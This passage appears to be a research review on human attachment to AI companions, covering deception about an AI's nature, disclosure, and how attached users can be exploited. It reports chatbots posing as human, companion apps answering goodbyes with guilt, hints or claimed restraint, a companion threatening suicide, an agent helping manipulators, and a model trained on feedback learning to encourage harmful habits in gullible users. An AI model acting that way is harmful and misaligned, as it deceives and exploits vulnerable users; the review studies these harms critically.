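The debriefing questions provide limited evidence about attachment. Participants first reported whether they were surprised, whether knowing that the partner was an AI would have changed their responses, and which partner they thought was the AI and why. A second message then named the AI. Participants rated how convinced they had been that it was human and whether chatting with it felt different from chatting with a person, and described what they had liked most and least.

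None of these questions covered whether participants still trusted the partner, would miss it, or wanted to write to it again. For the question about changed responses, participants had to imagine having had an advance label, so it did not measure their feelings after the reveal either. The researchers gave the trust questionnaires only before the reveal, so the higher trust in the AI was measured while people were still deceived.

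The best evidence about feelings afterwards is a single written comment. The participant who had asked about AI wrote that she had become "really convinced" of the partner's life as a lonely programmer who missed his parents, and added, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Like Paul, who missed a woman he knew someone had invented, she accepted the truth and still described the persona as a friend. But people often take a while to adjust their language after a surprise, and the comment doesn't show how she felt a week later.

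### Shown what the chatbot was trying to do

A person can know from the start that a partner is an AI and still be wrong about why it behaves as it does. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) revealed to participants why an AI companion called Day behaved as it did. The 22 participants, mostly in their twenties, chatted with Day for about a month. They knew it was an AI, although the researchers had instructed it to present itself as human. They had to complete eight five-minute sessions but chatted for an average of 3.4 hours, about five times the minimum.

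Before each session, a second AI model read the whole chat history and wrote a plan for Day. This second model updated a psychological profile of the participant, chose memories to bring up, and set goals for the conversation. For one participant, the goals included understanding the roots of their guilt. Day also switched between two general strategies on fixed dates. In one, it kept pursuing a topic even when the participant tried to deflect, and in the other, it got "bored" and moved on.

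At the end, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. Participants first reread their conversations with Day and pointed out anything notable. They then saw anonymous excerpts from Day's conversations with other people. Finally, the researchers showed them the plans, including their own profile. The second stage resembles the afternoon when Jean Booth met another woman who thought Donnie was her boyfriend, except that Day had never promised to be exclusive.

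The reveal changed how all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations, but in different ways. One decided Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said the plans made no difference, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. A third participant liked the design but would rather not have known about it, because he would have kept looking for "hooks". Half reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them and realised it had often just been following its strategy. A few laughed at themselves for having tried to influence it.

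Even so, 16 of the 22 credited Day with adapting to them, and participants kept saying that it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, meaning that people treat an AI as a social partner while knowing it is artificial.

Continuing to use such language is weaker evidence of attachment than it may seem. People who say a car doesn't want to start don't believe it has desires. In Day's case, the words were also fairly accurate. The system contained a written goal to explore topics in depth, so a participant who said that Day wanted depth had understood the reveal.

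The study included no attachment scale, and the people asking the questions had built the chatbot, which may have discouraged harsh answers. The chatbot's hidden plan was also quite mild. A user might not mind learning that a companion had asked about her childhood to get to know her, but she might react very differently if the aim had been to sell her a subscription or get her to send money. The experiment suggests that people can go on accepting an AI partner after they learn that it has a hidden plan, but it didn't test a plan that was against their interests.

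Day sometimes seemed to be better company when it was honest. Five participants objected when it claimed to have done something physical, such as making coffee. One said that its story about lunch was meant to immerse her but did the opposite, and that she would have preferred it to say that it couldn't eat because it wasn't human. When someone already knows that their partner is an AI, a truthful reminder may strengthen the relationship by removing an irritating lie.

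### A weaker start and a broken bond

People feel less close to a partner labelled as an AI, but these studies don't show that telling someone the truth later weakens a bond they have already formed. In Kleinert's experiment, the people given the AI label formed a somewhat weaker bond from the start, and the others kept their false belief until long after the last measurement.

In the same experiment, people who read the AI's answers with a human label ended the deep talk at 4.48. They had gained 1.33 points during the talk, so they must have started it at about 3.15. If the researchers had told them afterward that their partner was an AI and asked again, many outcomes would have been possible.

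| If the reveal... | Average closeness afterwards |
|---|---|
| had no effect | 4.48 |
| did what an advance label would have done | About 3.7 |
| cancelled everything the deep talk had added | About 3.15 |
| also made people resent the deception | Below 3.15 |

The simple argument assumes the second row, but the published results fit all four. There are good reasons to expect a smaller drop than the second row shows. Most of the advance label's effect seems to have come from low expectations at the start, and a later reveal comes too late to lower those. The person has already written the longer answers and confided what they wanted to. Impressions can also outlast the evidence that produced them, as the experiments on belief perseverance found. After months rather than minutes, the person would also have formed habits, such as texting goodnight.

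There are equally good reasons to expect a larger drop. People who see an advance label learn that their partner is an AI, but people who find out later also learn that someone has been lying to them, and the lie may bother them more than the fact that their partner is a machine. Someone who has been planning a wedding also loses the marriage they expected, which a labelled partner would probably never have promised. Some people who learned that they had been catfished wanted no further contact even though the other person was human, so deception alone can be enough to end a relationship.

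The two forms of disclosure also reach different people. In the laboratory, students who saw the AI label stayed for the full exchange because they had agreed to take part and were getting €15. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike the idea of an AI companion can close the app when they see the label. A reveal comes too late for them to leave at the start. It reaches people who have already stayed for weeks or months, by which time those who found the partner dull will mostly have gone. Even if learning the truth had the same effect on everyone, the people who remained after a reveal would probably be more attached than those who had seen a label.

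An experiment that stops after 15 minutes, or after seven days, may not predict what happens a few weeks later, even with the same kind of disclosure. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) compared people's attachment to a new chatbot with their attachment to the AI companions they already had. The gap more than doubled between the first and second weeks, and by the fourth it was smaller than at the start. Only the second week's gap was statistically significant.

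### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured people's attachment to an AI partner both before and after they learned it was an AI. Kleinert's team could have, since they eventually had to tell participants about the deception. They told them by email two weeks after data collection ended, nearly four months after the earliest conversations. Many participants had probably forgotten their partner's name by then, and the team did not ask about closeness again.

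*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used the design needed to test whether attachment persists after disclosure, but applied it to advice. Participants got advice from an AI with a hidden incentive, then rated how accurate, balanced, biased and helpful the advice was and whether they planned to act on it. After learning about the incentive, they answered the same five questions again. They also answered general questions about trust in AI assistants before the conversation and after the reveal, to show whether one deceptive assistant had damaged trust in others. Replacing the questions about advice with questions about closeness would turn this into a small experiment on attachment.

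*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured participants' belief in a conspiracy before a conversation with a persuasive AI, after it, and after a correction. For the correction, participants first read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of the model, which had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions and rebutted each false claim. A similar correction might have helped Vera, who still believed her deceiver's declarations of love were sincere. However, the conversations in that study typically lasted five to ten minutes, and believing a conspiracy is different from being attached to the AI that argued for it.

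Better measures of attachment to an AI also exist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to a partner they knew was an AI. Each week they chose from pictures of overlapping circles like the ones Kleinert used, and at the end they rated how much they expected to miss the AI. The researchers then told them that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye and finishing immediately. This choice measures behavior, and saying goodbye takes a little time, so it complements ratings, which people can give without meaning them.

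A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to three groups that chat with the same AI for several weeks. One group would know from the beginning that it was an AI. Another would believe it was human and learn the truth halfway through. The last would believe it was human until the end. All three could keep writing to it after the halfway point, and would report how close they felt to it just before that point, just after it and some weeks later. The last group is necessary because closeness may rise or fall over several weeks even without disclosure.

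A fourth group could talk to a human who uses a false name and life story, and learn of the deception halfway through. If these people pulled away as sharply as those who found out about the AI, the lie would be the likely cause. If they stayed closer, the partner being an AI would matter too. The study would need about 260 people in each group, compared with 22 in total in Gressel's experiment, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Kleinert found between the labels.

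An experiment that set out to make people love someone who didn't exist would also be hard to justify, and an ethics board would be right to worry about it. Gressel and colleagues kept their study to seven days and ruled out romance partly because they did not want participants to become attached. They monitored the messages for signs of distress and reported none. But unless participants become somewhat attached, researchers can't test whether attachment persists after the reveal.

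Researchers could also study disclosures they didn't arrange. If users of a dating app like the ones Anthropic described learned that they had been chatting with AI personas, the app's records would show how often each user had written and paid before finding out, and whether they continued. Researchers would have to ask those who stopped whether they still missed the persona.

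## Attachment to partners known from the start to be AI

Some people fall in love with a chatbot they have always known is an AI. Their experience can show whether people must believe a partner is human to become attached, and whether the attachment lasts. It doesn't show how disclosure affects attachment, because nobody deceived them.

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community of that name with more than 27,000 members. They collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to sort them. One member announced her engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months of dating. Other members wear wedding rings or order mugs with their partner's portrait. In about 30% of the posts, the writer had been using the AI for more than six months.

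Few members seem to have set out to find a partner. About 10% of posts described a relationship that started by accident, mostly while the writer was using AI for work or other tasks, and 6.5% described a deliberate choice. ChatGPT, a general assistant, came up in 37% of posts. The companion app Replika came up in under 2%, though its users also have their own forum.

These percentages are rough. They count posts rather than people, and when the researchers repeated the sorting with a second model, its results agreed only moderately with the first model's. The paper also states that 72% of users are single, but that figure includes everyone who didn't mention a human partner.

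### Knowing and feeling at once

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people recruited through rednote, a Chinese social platform. The participants' relationships with AI partners had lasted from one month to almost five years, and ten also had a human partner. One woman said she knew her companion was just a server somewhere, but that when he asked about her day, "the butterflies in my stomach are entirely real."

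Pang and colleagues describe this as a "magic circle", a frame in which users choose to set disbelief aside. It closely resembles Walton's make-believe, and users have to work to maintain it. One woman invented a car crash that gave her partner amnesia so that she wouldn't have to admit the chatbot had run out of memory. Another said that constantly analysing the algorithm ruins the romance.

Some people, though, become attached without ignoring how the AI works. A member of the Reddit community regularly asked a companion called Wren about its code and how it produced its answers. The member said this openness had made them fall in love.

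When Pang and colleagues asked participants to describe their relationship, 12 called it virtual, four called it real, six called it both, and eight said it was changing from virtual to real. All of them knew that their partner was software. In the published list of participants, the median relationship had lasted four months among those who called it virtual and 11 months among the rest. People may come to see the relationship as real over time, as those eight reported, or people who see it as virtual may leave sooner.

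People who know that a partner is an AI may still come to think of it as real. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romance with an AI. Twelve also took part in a diary study, in which they had a week to review their old chats and pick out the important moments. One man said that when he was depressed, he started to think his companion was a real person. Another was cycling home in tears when he heard a noise and wondered whether his companion had come into the real world to find him. He stopped and looked around for a long time. A third had told his companion that he would go to her when he died.

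Four of the 16 participants said things suggesting that they might one day share a reality with the companion, in this life or the next. Yet they would presumably have said yes if asked whether their partner was an AI. The researchers recruited most participants through online communities about AI companions, so a quarter is not an estimate for users in general.

### Breaking up and going back

Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had broken up with their companion, and five of the seven had gone back. One was a 20-year-old woman who stopped talking to her companion after she began to wonder whether he liked her or had simply been programmed to act that way. She had always known he was an AI, and doubting his affection is probably the closest that a user who already knows can come to a disclosure.

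She couldn't stay away from her AI partner for more than a few days. Whenever she came across something fun or good to eat, she had nobody to tell. She said that being without him "feels like taking drugs", apparently meaning withdrawal. In terms of the earlier model of staying in contact, she went back for the comfort of the conversations and doesn't seem to have settled her doubts first. Another participant left because he was ashamed and returned because he was lonely. A third went back after about a year.

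Others left without much trouble. One man lost interest once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Another woman ended the relationship because her companion had never watched a film with her and could discuss one only by looking up what to say. These people seem to have left when they needed the companion less or wanted something it couldn't give them, and none of them left because they had learned it was an AI.

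Even an AI companion that tries to discourage a user's love may not succeed. One woman told her companion that she loved him, and for three or four days he turned her down and said she should love someone in the real world. She replied that she knew exactly how she felt and that his refusals were hurting her, and he eventually agreed to be with her.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

All of these studies recruited people who were already attached, so they can't show how an ordinary person would respond. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, addressed this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited a sample of 2,028 adults matched to the UK census and randomly assigned each person to a warmer or colder chatbot. Participants talked to it for five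 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional topics and others about UK policy.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's warmth by changing the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text as it writes. They trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five strengths of the vector, from −1 to +1.

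The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference with a warm model |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health after a month | None |
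| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Six points of extra sadness is modest, but the participants hadn't chosen these chatbots and spent less than an hour a week with them. The result is the best evidence that attachment to a partner known to be AI isn't limited to people who seek it out. Most of the effects peaked at a strength of 0.5, below that of the warmest model. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

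Participants also tired of the warm models. In the first session, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four. Meanwhile, they grew sadder at the end of conversations. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the models more while liking them less, a pattern also found in addiction. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The approaching end may have made them notice a bond that was no stronger than before.

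The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over the month but liked it less. Since 68% of all participants wanted it more and 41% liked it less, about 28% would show both even if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern.

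At the end, 44% of participants said goodbye to the AI. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as in a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain the goodbyes. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

Over the month, participants who talked to a warm model also became more likely, by about five points, to think that AI systems are actually conscious, although most still thought they are not. A single conversation had no clear effect. A companion app can therefore truthfully tell users that they are talking to an AI while its warmth gradually makes them more likely to think that AI is conscious.

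### When the company changes the partner

A product update changes an AI partner without changing what the user believes about it. Users' reactions to updates can therefore show what they are attached to when they already know the partner is an AI. These reactions can't show how users would respond to discovering that a partner is an AI, because disclosure changes their beliefs while the partner's messages stay the same.

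In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay from its app. Pang and colleagues recount that moderators of the app's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines, and that users described grief comparable to losing a human partner. After a backlash, Replika restored the feature for existing users. Losing a sexual outlet might explain anger more easily than grief. Many users seem to have felt that their partner had rejected them or turned into someone else.

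OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected were about coping with model updates and loss. One member wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Another had applied for a 13-hour shift to earn money to get GPT-4o back. The posts show that some users grieved deeply, but people who barely noticed the change had little reason to post, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common this grief was.

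They mostly missed their partner's way of talking and their shared history. After an update, one of Pang's participants felt that her lover "had been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face". She had always known he was software, and his name and picture were the same, but he no longer sounded like himself. If people deceived by an AI are attached to the same things, learning that it is an AI doesn't necessarily take any of them away.

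Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants separated the companion from the company behind it, and blamed the company or its regulators when something went wrong. One woman's companion, which ran on Claude, had promised to love her forever, but later said it couldn't promise that because the company might alter it at any time. They argued, but she blamed tighter safety rules. Some fraud victims likewise blamed the criminal and missed the persona, so people can make this separation whether or not they have been defrauded.

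Character.AI, a platform where users create characters and talk to them, could have provided a much larger test. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable offer, and linked them to support resources.

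According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer in Character.AI's auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, bid more than $32 million, and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and still needs court approval, with hearings set for 7 and 8 December. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a mystery company.

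The platform has stayed online during the bankruptcy, so no one has lost a companion because of it yet. But the case shows that a company can sell a persona along with everything its users have confided. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of users' data. The company replied that the buyer intends to run the platform and is not a data buyer. Even so, users could soon be talking to the same characters under an owner they know nothing about.

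### The case that these bonds are harmless or good

Many people in these relationships say they are better off, and some describe specific benefits. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, talks to his companions for about 20 minutes when he has a meltdown between therapy sessions, then goes back to his family in the living room. A woman with depression and anxiety takes her medication more reliably. Another called her romance "a trial run". Her companion kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people, and she started college with the confidence to make friends.

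In the Reddit community, 25% of posts described a clear net benefit and 3% a clear net harm. Most posts didn't address benefit or harm, but about five in six of those that did were positive. One member wrote that a companion "will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money," which is a considerable advantage for someone whose human partners have done those things.

Defenders can also argue that critics shouldn't compare a chatbot with a loving spouse. It may well be a poor substitute for one, but many of these users had nobody to talk to. Grief at losing a companion isn't evidence of harm, because people also grieve for friends who were good for them. If users know what they are talking to, their fondness need not involve any mistake. Much of the distress users report comes from other people. One man lies to his friends about his companion because they are strongly against AI, and some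 members of the Reddit community said their families treated them as if they had lost their minds.

Kirk's experiment gives this view some support. After a month, people who used warm models had no worse emotional or social health than people who used cold ones. The result for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a very small average harm.

The experiment also found no benefit. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A sample of ordinary adults might hide a real benefit for the loneliest or serious harm to a few. Pang and colleagues mention two people who died by suicide after intense involvement with a chatbot, a Belgian man and a 14-year-old boy in Florida. We can learn very little about the risk of something so rare from an average over 2,000 people who talked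 for ten minutes a day.

The positive accounts are also weaker evidence than they seem. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants stopped taking his anxiety medication and gave up therapy, and he counted this among the benefits. He may be right, but nobody asked the people who had treated him. The Reddit posts came from a forum whose members welcome good news, and the researchers could see only the top-ranked posts. People who had quit in disgust were unlikely to post there.

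Pang and colleagues suggest that AI amplifies whatever state the user is already in, which would explain why some people thrive and others decline. Their own cases don't fit this very well. One woman modelled her companion on a violent former boyfriend while she was having suicidal thoughts. She gradually reshaped it into a kinder partner, and said she had become calmer at work and much more confident. If AI simply amplified her state, she should have got worse. One could still fit her case to the theory by saying she was ready to heal, but only because we know how things turned out.

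The evidence that attachment to a partner known to be AI is harmless is fairly good for most adults over a few weeks. The evidence that it benefits people consists of believable individual stories that no trial has yet confirmed. Neither is much of a guide to what happens over several years.

### From choosing an AI to being tricked by one

People can love an AI while fully understanding what it is, so a deceived person who still loves one after disclosure isn't necessarily in denial. Her attachment may now be like that of the Reddit community's members, though it began in a much worse way, with deception. Half-belief may still explain a particular case, but attachment to an AI doesn't require it.

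It is harder to say how many deceived people would end up there, partly because users who knew their partner was an AI had accepted that, and many deceived people never would have. The accidental romances and Kirk's random assignment weaken this objection, since they show that people can become attached without having wanted an AI companion. But all of those people could stop as soon as the idea of an AI companion put them off.

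The two groups also expect different things. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she was pregnant, and they acted out the check-ups and shopped for baby clothes. She enjoyed planning a future that she knew was a story. Jean Booth expected the future she planned with Donnie to happen, so she had to give up something that users who knew their partner was an AI haven't had to.

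Deceived users also have to deal with betrayal. The nearest equivalent among knowing users is an update that makes a companion turn cold. A member of the Reddit community couldn't stop crying when her AI husband of ten months rejected her, and she blamed OpenAI: "They changed what we love." She could still believe in the husband she had before the update and hope that the company would bring him back. Deceived users have no honest earlier version to go back to, because the deception began with the first message. They can blame the operator and keep loving the persona, as some fraud victims did, but the persona also told them it was human.

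The studies of users who knew their partner was an AI can't show whether this makes her bond more fragile than one a person chose, because none of those users had to forgive a partner for pretending to be human.

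## How an attached user can be exploited after disclosure

A user who learns that her partner is an AI may still want to hear from it, feel guilty about leaving it and hope that its affection is real. Whoever runs it still has everything she confided, and can use that and her feelings to exploit her even though she no longer thinks it is human. Most of the evidence comes from people who knew from the start that their partner was an AI, so applying it to people who found out later is an extrapolation.

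### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Users who already want to stay need little persuading. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in each of three collections. The rate exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants who chose to say goodbye reported more distress at parting than those who didn't. An app that responds manipulatively to goodbyes will therefore tend to reach its more attached users, whether or not anyone intended it.

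The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and send a farewell from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies per app, and two researchers judged each reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed her for an answer, ignored the goodbye or claimed to hold her back.

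PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the average across all six is 31%. GPT-4o played the users in these conversations, although Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* describes them as conversations in which users announced that they were leaving. GPT-4o had only just started chatting with each companion, so the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has talked to them for months.

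To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, knowing it was an AI, and then say goodbye. The chatbot sent one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply was worded slightly differently there.)

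| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Claims to restrain the user | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints at something left to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

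The researchers report that manipulative replies increased the number of messages by up to 14 times, though the published averages give almost 16. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

Hints made participants curious, and the pushier replies made some angry enough to write back, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

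The hint that worked best did the company no measurable harm, since people who read it were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read the neutral reply. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are poor at detecting this tactic. But people in the experiment rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they may have noticed it and not minded much.

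### Feeling guilty about leaving software

Guilt explained none of the extra messages either. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and these participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A further experiment, which tested only the curiosity tactic, found that it was no easier to keep people chatting after a 15-minute conversation than after a five-minute one. These experiments can't rule out that guilt matters much more after six months.

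*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but felt negligent for having created something whose existence depended on their conversations. The user wanted to know how it would go on if they could no longer talk to it, and had avoided the companion for a day because the question was so uncomfortable. The paper also cites reports of guilt and shame among people who deleted a companion or left it idle.

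Some companions encourage users to worry about them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI as young adults, apparently including many from their other study of such romances. Thirteen shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and didn't believe her when she swore she did. She came to think that he might need company more than she did. She suspected that the platform was using some of his messages to get her to chat, but she worried about him anyway.

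Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. She left anyway. She knew the companion wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

### Hope and confidences

A user may accept that her partner is an AI and still be unsure whether it cares about her. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees sensed that her companion's words might be deceptive but was still very moved by them. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) quotes a user who was moved to tears by words that might not be real.

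This uncertainty leaves room for hope, which a companion's messages can encourage. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would right away, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". An AI label wouldn't have contradicted his answer, which was only about what he would do if he came into the real world.

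The same woman thought her companion cared about her because he brought up small details she had mentioned days before. From a person, this is some evidence of affection, since people tend to forget things they don't care about. But a system that stores every message can do it for anyone. Knox and colleagues list such exact, lasting memory among the traits that could make a companion harmful.

What users confide can also be used to help them. A man with autism paid $40 for a companion whose invented past resembled his own, including a family that disliked his autism. He thought it was worth the money for his mental health. Chen and Hiniker define a "relationship-based deceptive pattern" as a design that exploits people's impulse to build relationships so that they benefit the product rather than themselves. His case may not fit this definition, because he knew what he was buying and seems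 to have benefited.

A criminal could use the same material for blackmail. This is a reasonable extrapolation from human romance fraud, in which some fraudsters have blackmailed victims with webcam recordings. The criminal would still have the material after disclosure, so even a user who had come to hate the persona would be just as exposed.

### Admitting to being an AI

Like Vera's deceiver, an AI persona could also admit to a lie the user no longer believes while insisting that the love is real. The admission seems to go against the persona's interests, so it makes the persona appear honest. But how strongly it should count as evidence of honesty depends on when it is made.

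Suppose a user thinks the operator behind a persona is equally likely to be honest or to be exploiting her. Suppose also that 90% of honest operators would volunteer at the start that the persona is an AI, compared with 10% of exploitative ones. If her operator does so, her confidence that it is honest should rise from 50% to 90%. Once she has found proof, though, denial is pointless and nearly every operator would admit it. If 95% of both kinds would, the admission should leave her confidence at 50%. These numbers are invented, but an admission isn't evidence of honesty whenever both kinds of operator are equally likely to make it.

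People don't always reason this way. Jean Booth trusted Clinton because he admitted he was a scammer, even though she had just accused him of being one. Even an operator who had earned a user's trust might not know whether the software loves that user.

An AI can also become more appealing by being open about its nature. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants sent his AI companion photographs of his terrible staff meals, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. The wish was touching partly because she couldn't fulfil it, and he was deeply moved. "She actually knows that she's virtual," he said.

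His companion didn't use the admission to get anything. No experiment seems to have tested an AI persona that confesses to a deception and then makes a request, so the comparison with Vera is an extrapolation. The AI may also have an advantage over a human deceiver, because a user may never be able to disprove its declarations of love. Maria Grette could fly to Abuja, meet the man who had deceived her and judge his friendship over the following years, but no meeting could show a user whether an AI loves her.

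### Asking for money

AI can persuade strangers to give away money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,888 people. Most chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and the rest had an unrelated conversation with an AI. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

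The experiment did not test attached users or persuasion after disclosure, because the persuaders were strangers and the researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The donations were also small and went to a real charity.

The AI's advantage may not carry over to romance. In related experiments on political opinions, it seemed to come from how much information the AI could supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the message length and speed of champion debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A lover's plea depends much less on facts. But people in the donation experiment also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and the researchers Hackenburg and colleagues note that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. A companion can also repeat its request every day, which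 might offset the fading.

In Gressel's week-long experiment, 46% of participants installed an app at the request of an AI partner, but they thought the partner was human. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who are attached to an AI and know it is one will give it an amount of money that matters to them.

### Criminal intent

A criminal, a company's commercial interests or a model's training could each produce the same clingy message. Criminal intent is the best documented of the three, but the evidence comes from human romance fraud, where insiders have described the playbooks and victims have described scammers' confessions. There seems to be no published case of a criminal exploiting someone who already knew the persona was an AI.

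A criminal who wanted to exploit an attached user could probably get help from a freely available model. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests for an AI agent, a system that can use tools and carry out tasks. Half came from imaginary users who wanted to manipulate someone, for example by deceiving them, isolating them or making them dependent, and half from imaginary users who feared that someone was manipulating them. The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a model small enough for a personal computer. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, it gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests. A general safety instruction reduced this only to 60%.

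A filter designed for this kind of harm reduced it to zero, but it blocked whatever GPT-4o-mini had marked as harmful, so that model was almost certain to find no harm in what remained. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful help after filtering. For the unfiltered agent, the paper gives GPT-5.4's figure as 36%, about half of GPT-4o-mini's. However, another percentage in the same row, 48.2%, is impossible with 55 requests but possible with 110, so the 36% probably covers both kinds of request. If so, the two judges roughly agree.

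The benchmark shows that one small model, with no attacker-specific safeguards, would often help a person manipulate someone else. It is weak evidence about the leading models. The benchmark had no real targets, so it doesn't show that the advice would have worked.

Borrowing an idea from a story by Ted Chiang, Knox and colleagues speculate that a criminal could copy a user's AI companion, subject the copy to simulated torture and demand money to stop. The criminal would not need a false identity. The threat would work only on someone who knew that their companion was software, since nobody else would believe it had been copied.

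### Commercial incentives

Companies have a financial reason to keep users talking. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited earned money mainly from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and Flourish was the only one that sold no premium extras. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI companion that would angrily block her during arguments. Winning it back used up her free messages quickly, and then she had to pay for more.

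It is much harder to show that a company wanted its companions to behave this way. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. Replika carried no advertising and had more than twice Chai's rate. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of a business model from the apps' other differences.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but they inferred the design from chats and interviews. Several of their participants were dating general assistants such as ChatGPT. A user of the platform had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character with a mental illness from a book. The platform made the companion available and failed to stop the threat, but it's possible that nobody there intended it.

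### Training for engagement

A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on simulated users' ratings. In one set of conversations, users discussed problems such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful habit.

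Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from background information suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. Someone attached to a companion may well show the same signs of dependence.

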